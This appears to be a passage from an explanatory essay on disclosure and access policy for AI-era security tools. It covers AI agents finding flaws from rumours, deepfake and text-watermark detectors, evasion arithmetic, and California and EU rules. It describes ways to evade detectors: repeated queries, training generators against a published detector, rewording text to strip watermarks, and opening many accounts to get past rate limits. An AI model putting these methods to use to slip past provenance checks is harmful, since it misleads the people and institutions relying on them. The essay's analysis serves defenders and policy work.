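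Attackers may not even need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, writes that "a mere rumor of an exploit" is enough. He relays the account of an open-source maintainer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it from that description. The maintainer realised that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

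If he is right, a private channel can fail even if nobody leaks a document. An engineer at one of about 200 Glasswing organisations might mention that the team is working late on a particular part of a program, and a listener could use that to find the flaw. But the story comes from a skilled programmer who knew the software well, and a criminal following the same rumour might not find it. Nobody has yet measured how often a rumour is enough to lead someone to a flaw.

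### The dispute over the excluded

Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share warnings about computer threats, warned against opening the scheme too soon. According to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*, the group argued in a bulletin that wider access could lead to leaks and put health care at risk, because hospitals depend on old systems and an attack can harm patients.

Health-ISAC's precedent was Cobalt Strike, a program that simulates break-ins so that organisations can test their defences. Criminals have used it against hospitals and others since it appeared in 2012. Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner made no real progress against the abuse until 2023, when they seized internet domains. In Health-ISAC's view, a defensive tool that criminals obtain can harm hospitals for a decade, which is a strong reason for hospitals to accept being left out of early access to the AI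 system.

The bulletin suggested that the restriction might not last as long as Anthropic intended, and mentioned claims that unauthorised people had already gained access to Mythos. GLM-5.3 has since weakened the case for excluding anyone, because if a criminal can download a similar tool, keeping Mythos from a hospital's security team does less to protect the hospital.

Most small organisations would gain little even if they were invited. Cleaveland doubts they would find the time to train and run their own AI defenders, as with free software. A clinic that used Mythos to check its scanner might receive a report and a working exploit for a flaw that only the manufacturer can repair.

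She proposes that AI companies give early access to shared service centres, which could use the models on behalf of small organisations. That would also let more people into the private channel, which Health-ISAC feared.

Other excluded parties could use the model immediately. A reader of Schneier's post identified the maintainer in the story as one of the people behind OCaml, a programming language, and relayed his half-joking request for somebody at Glasswing to give his team access. Small software makers are in a similar position. They have the code and can change it, and their customers include many organisations that will never have a security team. The clinic would benefit far more if the company that makes its appointment software were given the model than if the clinic were given it.

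### Whether safer software reaches the clinic

The best argument for selecting large software makers is that their products are so widely used. A clinic probably has Windows on its desks, a browser from Google or Apple, and an online service that runs on Amazon's or Microsoft's computers. If the provider fixes the online service, the clinic is safer the same day without doing anything. Its browser becomes safer when the update arrives.

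Fixes take longer to reach installed software. Mosk's data stop at the maker's repair and do not show whether users installed it, so they cannot be used to measure how much safer anyone outside the partner firms became. *SoK* cites a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to patch half the machines and manual updates took 41.

Specialised software can be used just as widely even if its maker was not selected. In May 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Canvas, an online system for schools and universities. Cleaveland writes that this disrupted classes for 30 million users at more than 8,000 institutions. Most of these institutions could not have repaired the flaw themselves, but a single repair by Canvas's maker could have protected them all. The maker was not among the twelve launch partners, and dozens of similar companies supply schools, doctors' surgeries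 and water utilities.

A harder problem is that Anthropic's rules could leave some of the poorest defenders with the least improved products. The Chinese firms with the most published flaws in Mosk's main comparison were Tenda, with 526, and TOTOLINK, with 380. Both make routers, and attackers use such flaws to build large networks of infected devices. The rules permanently exclude both firms, however good their security staff, and an organisation that buys the cheapest router it can find may well own one of theirs. The firms can use Chinese models instead, and GLM-5.3 may now give them much of what they were missing.

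A clinic with an unsupported computer fares worst under this arrangement. The partners' searches may turn up a flaw that has been in Windows for fifteen years. Microsoft fixes it in the current version and publishes a notice, and an attacker can use a language model to work out from the notice how to exploit the flaw. The old computer that runs the clinic's scanner still has the flaw and won't receive an update.

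## Does making a detector of AI-generated media public make it useless?

Publishing a detector lets more people check what they have received, but it also lets forgers find out which fakes will pass. A notice about a flaw in Windows helps attackers too, but it comes with a repair for everyone whose computer still receives updates, while publishing a detector doesn't repair anything.

Suppose a teenager makes a fake video of a classmate, and their school's detector flags it. If he can use the same detector at home, he can keep making small changes and retesting the video until it passes. A skilled forger can also train a generator, the AI system that makes the fakes, to get past the detector. In one common way of building generators, engineers pair the generator with a second program that classifies pictures as real or generated, and adjust the generator until the second program can't distinguish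 them. A forger with a copy of a published detector can use it as the second program.

### The detection dilemma

The more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily forgers can get around it. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) named this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. They describe five levels of detector exposure and use invented characters, including a school bully and the technical head of a government propaganda unit, to show which forgers each level would help.

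| What outsiders get | Which forgers it helps |
|---|---|
| The trained detector, to run themselves | Skilled forgers, who can train generators to pass it, and then everyone who uses their software |
| Unlimited queries to a detector that somebody else runs | Anyone determined enough to keep testing altered copies |
| The detector's design, without its trained parameters | Forgers with the data, computers and staff to train their own version |
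| Limited queries, for approved users only | Forgers who can break into an approved user's account |
| Nothing, not even news that the detector exists | Nobody directly |

In one example from Leibowicz and colleagues, a researcher uses all the public detectors to train a generator that defeats them, and publishes it. A student who wants to make funny clips adds the code to a free video editor. A bully who could never have beaten a detector by himself can now do it by downloading the editor. Scripts spread software attacks to unskilled people in much the same way in the 1990s. Leibowicz and colleagues add that such people often don't bother to get the new editor, because they already use other software.

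A company can also expose a detector just by using it. If a social network labels fakes as soon as people upload them, anyone can test a fake against the detector by uploading it. A delayed response that doesn't identify the offending video reveals less, and counting fakes without acting on them reveals nothing. But the bully only wants his video to stay up for a few hours, and a delay that protects the detector gives him that time.

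Some researchers publish ways of beating detectors on the principle that security through obscurity is harmful. Leibowicz and colleagues object that fraud prevention has often relied on "a period of obscurity". They give no example, but one might be a bank that introduces a new check on card payments and catches thieves until they work out which payments it blocks. The check can be worth having even if it stays secret for only six months, provided the bank has another one ready.

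They don't recommend complete secrecy either. If developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will never get the latest tools. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", a middle level at which a few trusted organisations hold the strongest detectors and others use weaker ones through accounts with limits. This advice came from three one-hour workshops with ten experts, so it is informed opinion that nobody had tested.

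### A thousand tries

Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger with unlimited queries can beat a detector that is 99.9 per cent accurate by testing 1,000 altered copies on average. If each copy has a chance p = 0.001 of passing, the average number of tries is 1/p, or 1,000. Some forgers are luckier than others, and half of them succeed by about the 693rd try. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

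1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If the service allows only 20 queries, this comes to about 2 per cent. With 1,000 queries, it is 63 per cent.

A limit of 20 queries per account works only if a forger can't open more accounts. Someone with 35 accounts has 700 queries and a slightly better than even chance of success. A propaganda unit would open that many accounts, though the teenager might not.

The calculation also assumes that each altered copy has the same chance of getting through, whatever happened to the last one. But copies of the same video have a lot in common, so a detector that catches one will probably catch the next. Suppose that a tenth of fakes have some feature that lets one altered copy in 100 through, and that the others never get through. The detector still misses one copy in 1,000 on average. A forger's chance of getting at least one copy through with 20 queries hardly changes, at 1.8 per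 cent. With 1,000 queries, however, it is only 10 per cent, because nine forgers in ten have a video that will never pass.

The forger's attempts also aren't independent if he learns from each answer, which improves his chances. If the detector returns a score, he can keep the changes that lower it and undo the rest. Blaze's tenant worked out a master key in much the same way, by testing one notch at a time. A forger can also practise on a substitute detector and save his 20 queries for the most promising copies. The 2 per cent figure therefore applies to someone who makes random changes, and a skilled forger could do much better. Returning only "yes" or "no" would make it harder for him to learn, but not impossible.

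### Retraining compared with patching

People who favour publishing AI research often borrow arguments from software security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn that these arguments may not apply to AI research. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it, and whether there is an effective fix that people can afford to adopt.

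Withholding a software flaw may gain little, because attackers have a good chance of finding it themselves. A forger is unlikely to recreate a detector exactly, because it depends on the data its developer used, but he may be able to practise on a similar one, since changes that fool one detector often fool another. In that case, withholding the original mostly hinders people who can't build a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe make a related point about government propagandists, who might manage without published research. They argue that researchers should consider all wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power, and not only the most capable.

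Attackers can also easily use the knowledge in a detector. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the design of a detection system as defensive knowledge that can help an attacker, who learns from it what to avoid. A school gains little from the design because it only needs the detector's result. The defenders who can use the design are other developers, who might build a better detector.

The biggest difference between fixing a software flaw and fixing a detector is how long the repair lasts. A patch permanently removes the flaw from any machine that installs it, but a new generator soon appears after a detector is retrained. The developers of Grover, an AI system that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used it to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of these. Defenders outside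 a laboratory may not have such examples until forgers have already used them on somebody.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their contrast between AI and software is partly too favourable to software, because they assume that patches spread easily, and the clinic shows that they often don't. A detector that a company runs on its own computers avoids this problem, because every school that uses it gets the new version as soon as the company retrains it. That is faster than a printer patch reaches the clinic, although the retrained detector doesn't stay effective for as long as the patch does.

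Secrecy can't prevent a detector from failing on material unlike its training data. In a 2020 competition that Facebook funded, the entry that came first on Facebook's own test videos got about 83 per cent right. On videos from real users, it got about 57 per cent and fell to 905th place. The best entry on the users' videos got about 65 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Nobody had made those videos to evade detection. Detectors and generators have changed a great deal since then, so the scores are only a guide to how badly a detector can do outside the laboratory.

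Text detectors have a similar weakness. A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog quoted an account of Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for habits of style. According to the account, Pangram works because companies train today's language models to prefer some ways of writing to others, and older models that only imitated human writing were the hardest to detect. If that is right, Pangram could miss text from a new model trained differently, even if the model's developer had never seen the detector.

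### A public method and a secret key

A watermark is a signal that the maker of a generator places in its output. The detector looks for this signal instead of flaws or patterns typical of generated media, so the signal doesn't get harder to find as fakes improve. Unlike other detection methods, watermarking fits Kerckhoffs's principle, because the maker can publish the method and keep only a key secret.

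Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method for text. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it might choose "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. With a watermark, the number comes from a calculation that uses the secret key and the previous few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can tell afterwards that they followed its digits.

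The watermark depends on Claude having a choice of words, so it is weak in short passages, in factual statements with only one right word, and in a person's own writing that Claude has only proofread.

Anthropic's method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Google described the algorithm in *Nature* and released the code in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*. Neither the published description nor the code includes the key that a particular company uses. A key is also harder to rediscover than a software flaw, because it is random and can't be found by studying the algorithm. An attacker has to steal it or work it out from the output.

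If the key does leak, changing it protects only new material. Existing pictures and text keep the old mark, much as printers already in offices kept Brother's old passwords. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with Google DeepMind's watermark for pictures. An encoder adds an invisible pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder looks for that pattern. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but the decoder must still recognise everything that earlier encoders marked. A weakness in an encoder may therefore remain for years.

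Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible. They trained the system to withstand ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, and tried to make deliberate attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. They think the mark is particularly easy to remove if anyone can download the decoder, whereas a company that only lets people send queries to the decoder can limit how many they send.

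Watermarking doesn't help if the generator doesn't add a mark. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually leave out the watermarking step. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering the model's parameters instead, so that the mark appears in the text without a separate step. But this works only if the model's developers choose to do it, and a forger can pick another model.

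### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark for years without releasing it. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, recalls that he devised the scheme there in 2022 and a colleague built and tested it. He says OpenAI's leaders decided against it mainly because they feared customers would leave for a competitor without one. An August 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, OpenAI said at the time that it hadn't released the watermark because bad actors could easily get around it and it might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI.

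On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add a watermark called textGrain to ChatGPT's text in the European Union. It has published a technical report on the method and, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, also plans to release the technology as open source. But the key remains secret, and for now only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

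OpenAI's test results suggest that forgers don't need access to the detector to evade it. With a target of one false alarm in 100 unmarked passages, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 95 per cent of passages of 400. These passages were on subjects such as psychology, which allow plenty of choice between words, and the results for mathematics were much worse. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* reports that replacing a tenth of the words cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

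A student who rewrites a quarter of the words evades the detector about five times out of six without ever having used it. Making the detector public would still help him a little. If he changed only a tenth of the words, he would have about one chance in three of evading it, and he could use the detector to check whether he needed to change more. Without it he has to guess, which may deter a cautious student.

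OpenAI said it restricted the detector because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers*. If the detector flagged one honest essay in 100, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays could expect to accuse about ten students wrongly. Such errors would be a reason for caution even if no student tried to cheat the detector.

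### Removing a mark and forging one

Even if the key stays secret, forgers can run text through a public detector and use the results to remove a watermark, so that AI-written text passes as human, or to forge one. A forged watermark could make a genuine letter look as if ChatGPT had written it, or attribute an offensive text to a company whose model didn't produce it.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, built both kinds of attack to see how much a public detector would help attackers. They propose that a company use two keys, one available through a public detector and the other kept private. With this arrangement, attackers who could use the detector were not much better at removing watermarks than those who couldn't. This fits OpenAI's results, since a public detector can't add much to an attack that already works without one.

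Forgery was a more serious problem. Attackers could produce texts that passed the public detector, but a private test using both keys caught most of them, including those by attackers who adapted their methods. Milis and colleagues tested only their own versions of the watermarks, on open-weight models, so a commercial system might do better or worse.

Gowal and colleagues suggest a comparable safeguard for pictures. A company keeps a record of what its generator has produced and accepts a mark as genuine only if the picture also matches that record. In both schemes, the public gets a quick answer, while the company keeps something private for cases where the answer matters.

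The person in the disputed case then has to trust the company. If a public detector flags a job applicant's letter as AI-written, and she says that somebody forged the mark, only the company, which holds the private key, can settle the dispute. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes another watermark, distinguishes between letting everyone run a detector and letting everyone verify evidence that only the company could have created. The second is harder, because a public rule for checking a mark may also reveal how to make one. *DHMark* also describes a system called PVMark, in which the company keeps the key but supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the detector correctly. The applicant could then check the proof without learning the key.

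Even a watermark that nobody can forge doesn't prove that an AI wrote the whole passage, because someone can add sentences to text from ChatGPT and the watermark may survive.

### SynthID opens to everyone

Google has gradually opened its picture detector to more people. In May 2025 it opened a waiting list for journalists and researchers. That November, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could check a picture for Google's mark, SynthID. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its pictures in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI also opened a public checking tool, which other companies' programs can now query automatically. In October Google opened a website where anyone can check pictures, video and audio from its own products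 and from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao.

The website receives about a million requests a day, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. A forger who tests 700 copies of a video is much harder to notice among a million requests than among requests from a few hundred approved journalists. Google may still limit or block suspicious accounts, and nobody can download the decoder, so this is at most the second-highest of the five levels of exposure.

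It will be hard to tell whether the change helps forgers. Once someone has removed the mark from a picture, the detector can't distinguish it from a picture that never had one, so Google can't count the successful removals. People could check pictures in the Gemini app for nearly a year before Google opened the website, and Google presumably didn't see enough harm to stop. But Google also wants other companies to adopt SynthID, and a mark that the public can check is easier to promote.

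Besides evading detection, someone could use repeated tries to discredit a genuine photograph, altering copies until the detector flagged one as AI-made. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with its rivals at a setting that wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000. At that setting, this too would take 1,000 tries on average if the tries were independent. The public detector may use a stricter setting, which would raise the number.

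For most fakes, which watermarks the detector can find matters more than whether it is public. Google warns on its site that the detector is "not a general AI detector", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. It finds only the watermarks of companies that use SynthID. If the teenager made the video of his classmate with an app that doesn't use SynthID, the school will find no watermark, and he won't have needed to test any copies on the detector.

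## Who gets detection tools, and do they work for people with the least?

The classmate's school can at least run Google's check without asking permission. Before October 2026, people needed Google's approval to use its detector website. Those without it had to rely on the checks in Google's Gemini app, search engine and browser, and the Gemini check recognised only Google's own output.

*Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) found that most detectors were private tools that large companies used on their own platforms, open-source software written by researchers, or commercial products sold to almost anyone. Journalists and human rights groups could seldom use the private tools, and forgers could study the open-source and commercial ones as easily as those groups could.

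Several companies have since opened their detectors. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, surveyed them over the summer. The table also includes later changes described in OpenAI's help pages and in *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*, an article in the Polish magazine Wprost.

| Detector | Who can use it in late 2026 | What it checks |
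|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone who logs in, about 10 times a day | Pictures, video and audio from Google and its partners |
| OpenAI's verification page | Anyone | Pictures, audio and PDFs from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's text detector | Research institutions that OpenAI approves | Text with OpenAI's watermark |
| Meta's detector | Anyone | Pictures, video and audio from Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Anyone | Pictures and video from TikTok's owner, ByteDance |
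| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Broadcasters, news agencies and moderators; others can try a demonstration | Video from many generators |

Nvidia's is the only video detector in the table that doesn't depend on a mark left by the generator, and the only one the public can't fully use. The EBU got mixed results from the demonstration. Because the others rely on such marks, a head teacher who doesn't know which app made a video may have to try several websites.

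### Ten checks a day

Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required journalists to apply with an email address at their news organisation's own domain, linked to a Google account, and did not accept personal Gmail or Yahoo addresses. It warned that Google might be unable, for legal reasons, to support organisations in some countries. Successful applicants could expect an answer within a few weeks. A BBC reporter could easily meet these conditions, but they exclude a small-town radio station that runs its newsroom from a Gmail address. A few weeks is also too long to wait for a station that needs the tool days before an election.

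Google has now replaced vetting with a limit of ten checks a day, which Wprost reports is meant to hinder people testing ways to remove watermarks. The limit does slow down an attacker with one account, who would need about ten weeks to make the 693 tries that gave a forger an even chance of success. With 70 accounts, it would take only a day.

The limit also affects honest users. A local newspaper could use up its ten checks in an hour on election night, though several reporters could each log in. The Gemini app separately allows checks of about ten pictures and ten videos a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

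Larger organisations can connect a detector directly to their own systems. Search Engine Journal reported that Google launched a service for this in May 2026 but offered it only to selected partners. OpenAI lets anyone use its equivalent for free up to a limit, and newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for more. But connecting it takes a programmer, and the small-town radio station doesn't have one.

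### A confession in Myanmar

In a video that appeared in March 2021, a politician imprisoned by Myanmar's military government described giving gold and cash to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice seemed unnatural, and many people in Myanmar suspected a deepfake, a video made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. Amateur investigators ran it through a free online detector, which rated it fake with more than 90 per cent certainty.

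WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, thinks the video probably wasn't a deepfake. The people who ran the test didn't know how such detectors work or when they fail, and had no expert to ask. The result may also have distracted them from a better reason to doubt the confession, which is that the politician was a prisoner of the people who wanted it. Even a genuine recording wouldn't show that he was telling the truth.

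Anyone could use this detector, and it seems to have left its users worse informed. WITNESS concluded that open tools without support are "more dangerous than useful". But when it asked journalists, fact-checkers and activists in Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa who should get detectors, they wanted some open tools, particularly for the most vulnerable people. They worried that any organisation given the power to approve users might exclude them. An American company might see a country's largest newspaper as an obvious choice, while local people may know that its owner is close to the government.

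The participants wanted both open and controlled tools, with training for each, and somewhere to send the hardest cases. Stray and colleagues call this last idea "detection on demand", in which a group without the tool or the skill forwards a suspicious file to one that has them. The forger never gets to use the detector, and the journalist gets an explanation as well as a score. But the experts have to answer before the story spreads, and the journalist has to trust them.

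The organisation later set up such a service, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious recordings from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic specialists. In 2025 it published a benchmark called TRIED, which judges detectors by their accuracy, whether they work on the files people encounter in practice, and whether users can understand the results. The online detector in Myanmar would have done badly by that standard even if it had scored well in a laboratory.

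Many of the people WITNESS consulted had more ordinary problems than deepfakes. They often dealt with real videos that somebody had lightly edited or presented as footage of a different event. They asked for better ways to search for earlier copies of a video, which would help in these cases, where an AI detector would not.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose a fact-checking group runs 10,000 videos through a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real videos. If 1 per cent of the videos are fake, the detector flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are correct.

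The result depends heavily on how common fakes are among the videos tested. If a fifth are fake, about 83 per cent of the alarms are correct. People usually test a video because something about it seems odd, as they did in Myanmar, so the lower figure understates how often their alarms are correct. It is closer to what a website would get if it checked every video its users uploaded.

A trained analyst treats an alarm as a reason to investigate. She looks for the original file and checks who posted it first and whether the shadows and weather fit the supposed time and place. The detector helps her greatly, because it leaves her 590 videos to check instead of 10,000 and misses only five fakes. Someone who treats every alarm as proof would wrongly call 495 real videos fake.

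Those mistakes help people who want to discredit genuine evidence. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". The people who filmed the abuse then have to prove that their video is real, and a villager with a phone has fewer ways to do that than a television company.

Watermark detectors should produce far fewer false alarms, but people can misunderstand a correct result. In Google's sample result, the detector reports that a file "was made or edited with Google AI". As Search Engine Journal points out, the same message may therefore appear for an invented scene and for a retouched photograph of a real one. If an activist uses Google's AI to brighten a dark picture of a police beating, the police can truthfully say that Google's detector flagged it.

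The opposite mistake is to assume that a file without a watermark is real. iAfrica's *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally* raises this problem with Google's plan to promote the detector before Nigeria's 2027 election. In August the country's Defence Headquarters disowned an AI-generated video in which its Chief of Defence Staff appeared to make partisan statements. iAfrica argues that someone trying to deceive voters is unlikely to use a generator that leaves a watermark. Careless forgers probably will, since the big companies' apps are the easiest to use, but journalists can't use the detector to identify fakes made by careful ones.

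### Poor copies and neglected languages

People with few resources also tend to test lower-quality files. Google advises users to upload the best-quality copy they have, and OpenAI recommends the original exported file. A news agency can call the person who posted a video and ask for the original. A community group usually has only a copy that dozens of people have forwarded on a messaging app, and each forward may have compressed it again.

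The EBU found that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. It also cites a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own pictures after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the mark. Neither test gives an error rate, but people often crop pictures and photograph screens without meaning to deceive anyone.

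Poor copies can also cause more false alarms in a detector that looks for signs of forgery instead of a watermark. If compression raised the share of genuine videos wrongly flagged in the earlier example from 5 to 20 per cent, and the detector still caught 95 fakes, fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

Such detectors can also be less accurate on some faces than on others. Loc Trinh and Yan Liu of the University of Southern California reported in 2021 that error rates for three deepfake detectors differed by up to 10.7 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex. They found that most of the people in a widely used set of training videos were white. Detectors have changed since then, but a buyer in Nairobi or Manila still needs to know whose faces the developer tested them on.

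OpenAI has published detection results for text in all 24 official languages of the European Union. It wrote 500 English prompts, translated them into the other languages and checked how often its detector found the watermark in the answers. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text, the detector found the watermark in 69.0 per cent of the Spanish answers but only 42.2 per cent of the Romanian ones. OpenAI can improve the weaker results by strengthening the watermark. The test did not cover Hausa or Burmese. Google's detector website has opened only in English.

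Nobody is accused when the detector misses a watermark, so a miss puts a Romanian student in no more danger than a Spanish one. But if OpenAI let newspapers use the detector, a Romanian newspaper would have more trouble than a Spanish one tracing a flood of AI-written comments.

### A forum with two moderators

Small websites have a similar problem with images of child sexual abuse, and Stray and colleagues suggest that the ways of sharing deepfake detectors would be useful here too. The best-known tool is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009. It turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint that changes little when somebody resizes it or alters its colours. A website can then compare each upload's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, without storing those images.

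Microsoft provides PhotoDNA free, but only to organisations it has vetted, and child-protection bodies control access to the lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. Someone with his own copy of the software could keep altering an abuse image until its fingerprint no longer matched the original's, without needing the list. The fingerprints are also sensitive, because researchers have used them to reconstruct blurred likenesses of pictures.

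These reasons for secrecy are stronger than those most software makers can give, and the children in the pictures are among the people least able to protect themselves. But the restriction is hardest on a forum run by two volunteers, who may have no lawyer to read the agreement and no programmer to connect the software. If large sites check every upload and the forum doesn't, abusers have a reason to move there.

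ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that began in February 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It publishes free safety software, such as Coop, which helps moderators review reported material, and Osprey, which helps them spot patterns of abuse and act on them. Publishing these kinds of tools is much less risky than publishing a detector, because an abuser learns little from the layout of a moderator's screen.

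The forum can therefore use open software for its daily work and apply only for access to the fingerprints. It still needs someone to install the software and look at the reports, the same difficulty Nather described for dentists' offices with free security tools.

### Students accused by a detector

A student accused of using AI to write an essay has less say over the detector than any of these groups. The school chooses it, the company that sells it usually keeps the method secret, and the student sees only the result.

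In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of these essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors relied largely on how predictable the words were, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably, so a foreign student could be accused of using AI because of her limited English.

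The sample was small, and newer detectors work differently. In a 2025 study, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human-written passages of medium length or longer as AI-generated. So a school's choice of detector matters a lot, and the schools with the least money may well choose whatever is free.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism-detection software many universities already used, has claimed that its AI detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of human-written documents. It also tells teachers not to punish students based on the score alone. Vanderbilt University turned the feature off in 2023, after calculating that a 1 per cent error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it had submitted to Turnitin the year before. The university also objected that Turnitin had not explained in detail how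 the detector worked.

To defend herself, an accused student needs to know how often the detector is wrong about essays like hers, and she needs a teacher to look at her drafts and ask her about what she wrote. She doesn't need a copy of the detector. Turnitin could object that a detailed explanation would teach students how to avoid detection, but it could publish its error rates for short essays and for non-native speakers without giving away much about the method.

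Checking for a watermark might produce fewer false accusations, but OpenAI doesn't let schools use its text detector. It accepts applications only from institutions that study watermarks, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results. Even if schools had access, finding a watermark would not show whether the student had broken a rule. A student also couldn't clear her name by showing that her essay had no watermark, since she might have used another company's model.

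### California's free tool

California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024, requires any company whose publicly accessible generator has more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in the pictures, video and audio it produces, and to offer a free tool for finding that mark. The law doesn't cover text. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026), though the law's sponsor gives the date as 1 August. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

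Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all had public detection tools by the end of the summer, but two weeks after the law took effect, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported gaps in compliance. The state rewrote the law on 30 September, so any early count of compliance would soon have been out of date.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the state removed the law's million-user threshold, effective immediately. Small companies now have the same duty as large ones to provide a detection tool, though they can use another company's. Legislators wanted to include people who download an open-source generator, modify it and offer it to the public. Someone who runs a model at home and publishes only the fakes still seems to fall outside the law.

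The new version also has a security exception that lets companies place "reasonable limitations" on access to prevent malicious use of the tool. A limit of ten checks a day would probably qualify because anyone could still use the tool, but a waiting list restricted to approved journalists probably wouldn't, because the tool has to be open to the public. The exact scope of the exception won't be clear until a regulator or a court applies it. The law also forbids companies to demand more personal information than they strictly need, which should help people who would be afraid to identify themselves to check a video.

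Legislators dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible "AI-generated" label. ForensicVB, a company that supported the change, cited reports that abusers were putting such labels on real images of child abuse, hoping investigators would turn to other cases first. Because anyone can add such a label, it could have harmed the people it was supposed to protect.

From January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data in files and let users inspect it. This data records where a file came from and how it has changed. The requirement may help people with little time more than free detectors do, because they will be able to see the information where they see the picture, while a free detector helps only those who already suspect something and know where to look.

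### The European code

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated pictures, video, audio and text so that software can detect them. The Act leaves most of the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can choose to sign. Those that don't sign have to convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

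Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks and explain the results clearly. Detection is usually free, but the law firm Slaughter and May notes that smaller companies may charge for it if the tool is expensive to run. A newsroom might then have to pay to check output from a little-known generator, even though it can check Google's for free.

The code doesn't require companies to provide detectors that can recognise AI-generated material after somebody has removed the mark. An earlier draft did, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, but the final version treats the technology as not yet mature enough. Journalists would need these detectors against any forger who takes the trouble to remove the mark. But if the detectors were often wrong, requiring them could have repeated the mistake in Myanmar across Europe.

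The code treats text separately because text watermarks are less reliable. It doesn't require a watermark in passages shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. OpenAI gives only researchers access to its text detector and says this is consistent with its obligations. European schools therefore have no right to the detector or the key, even though their students' essays may contain the watermark.
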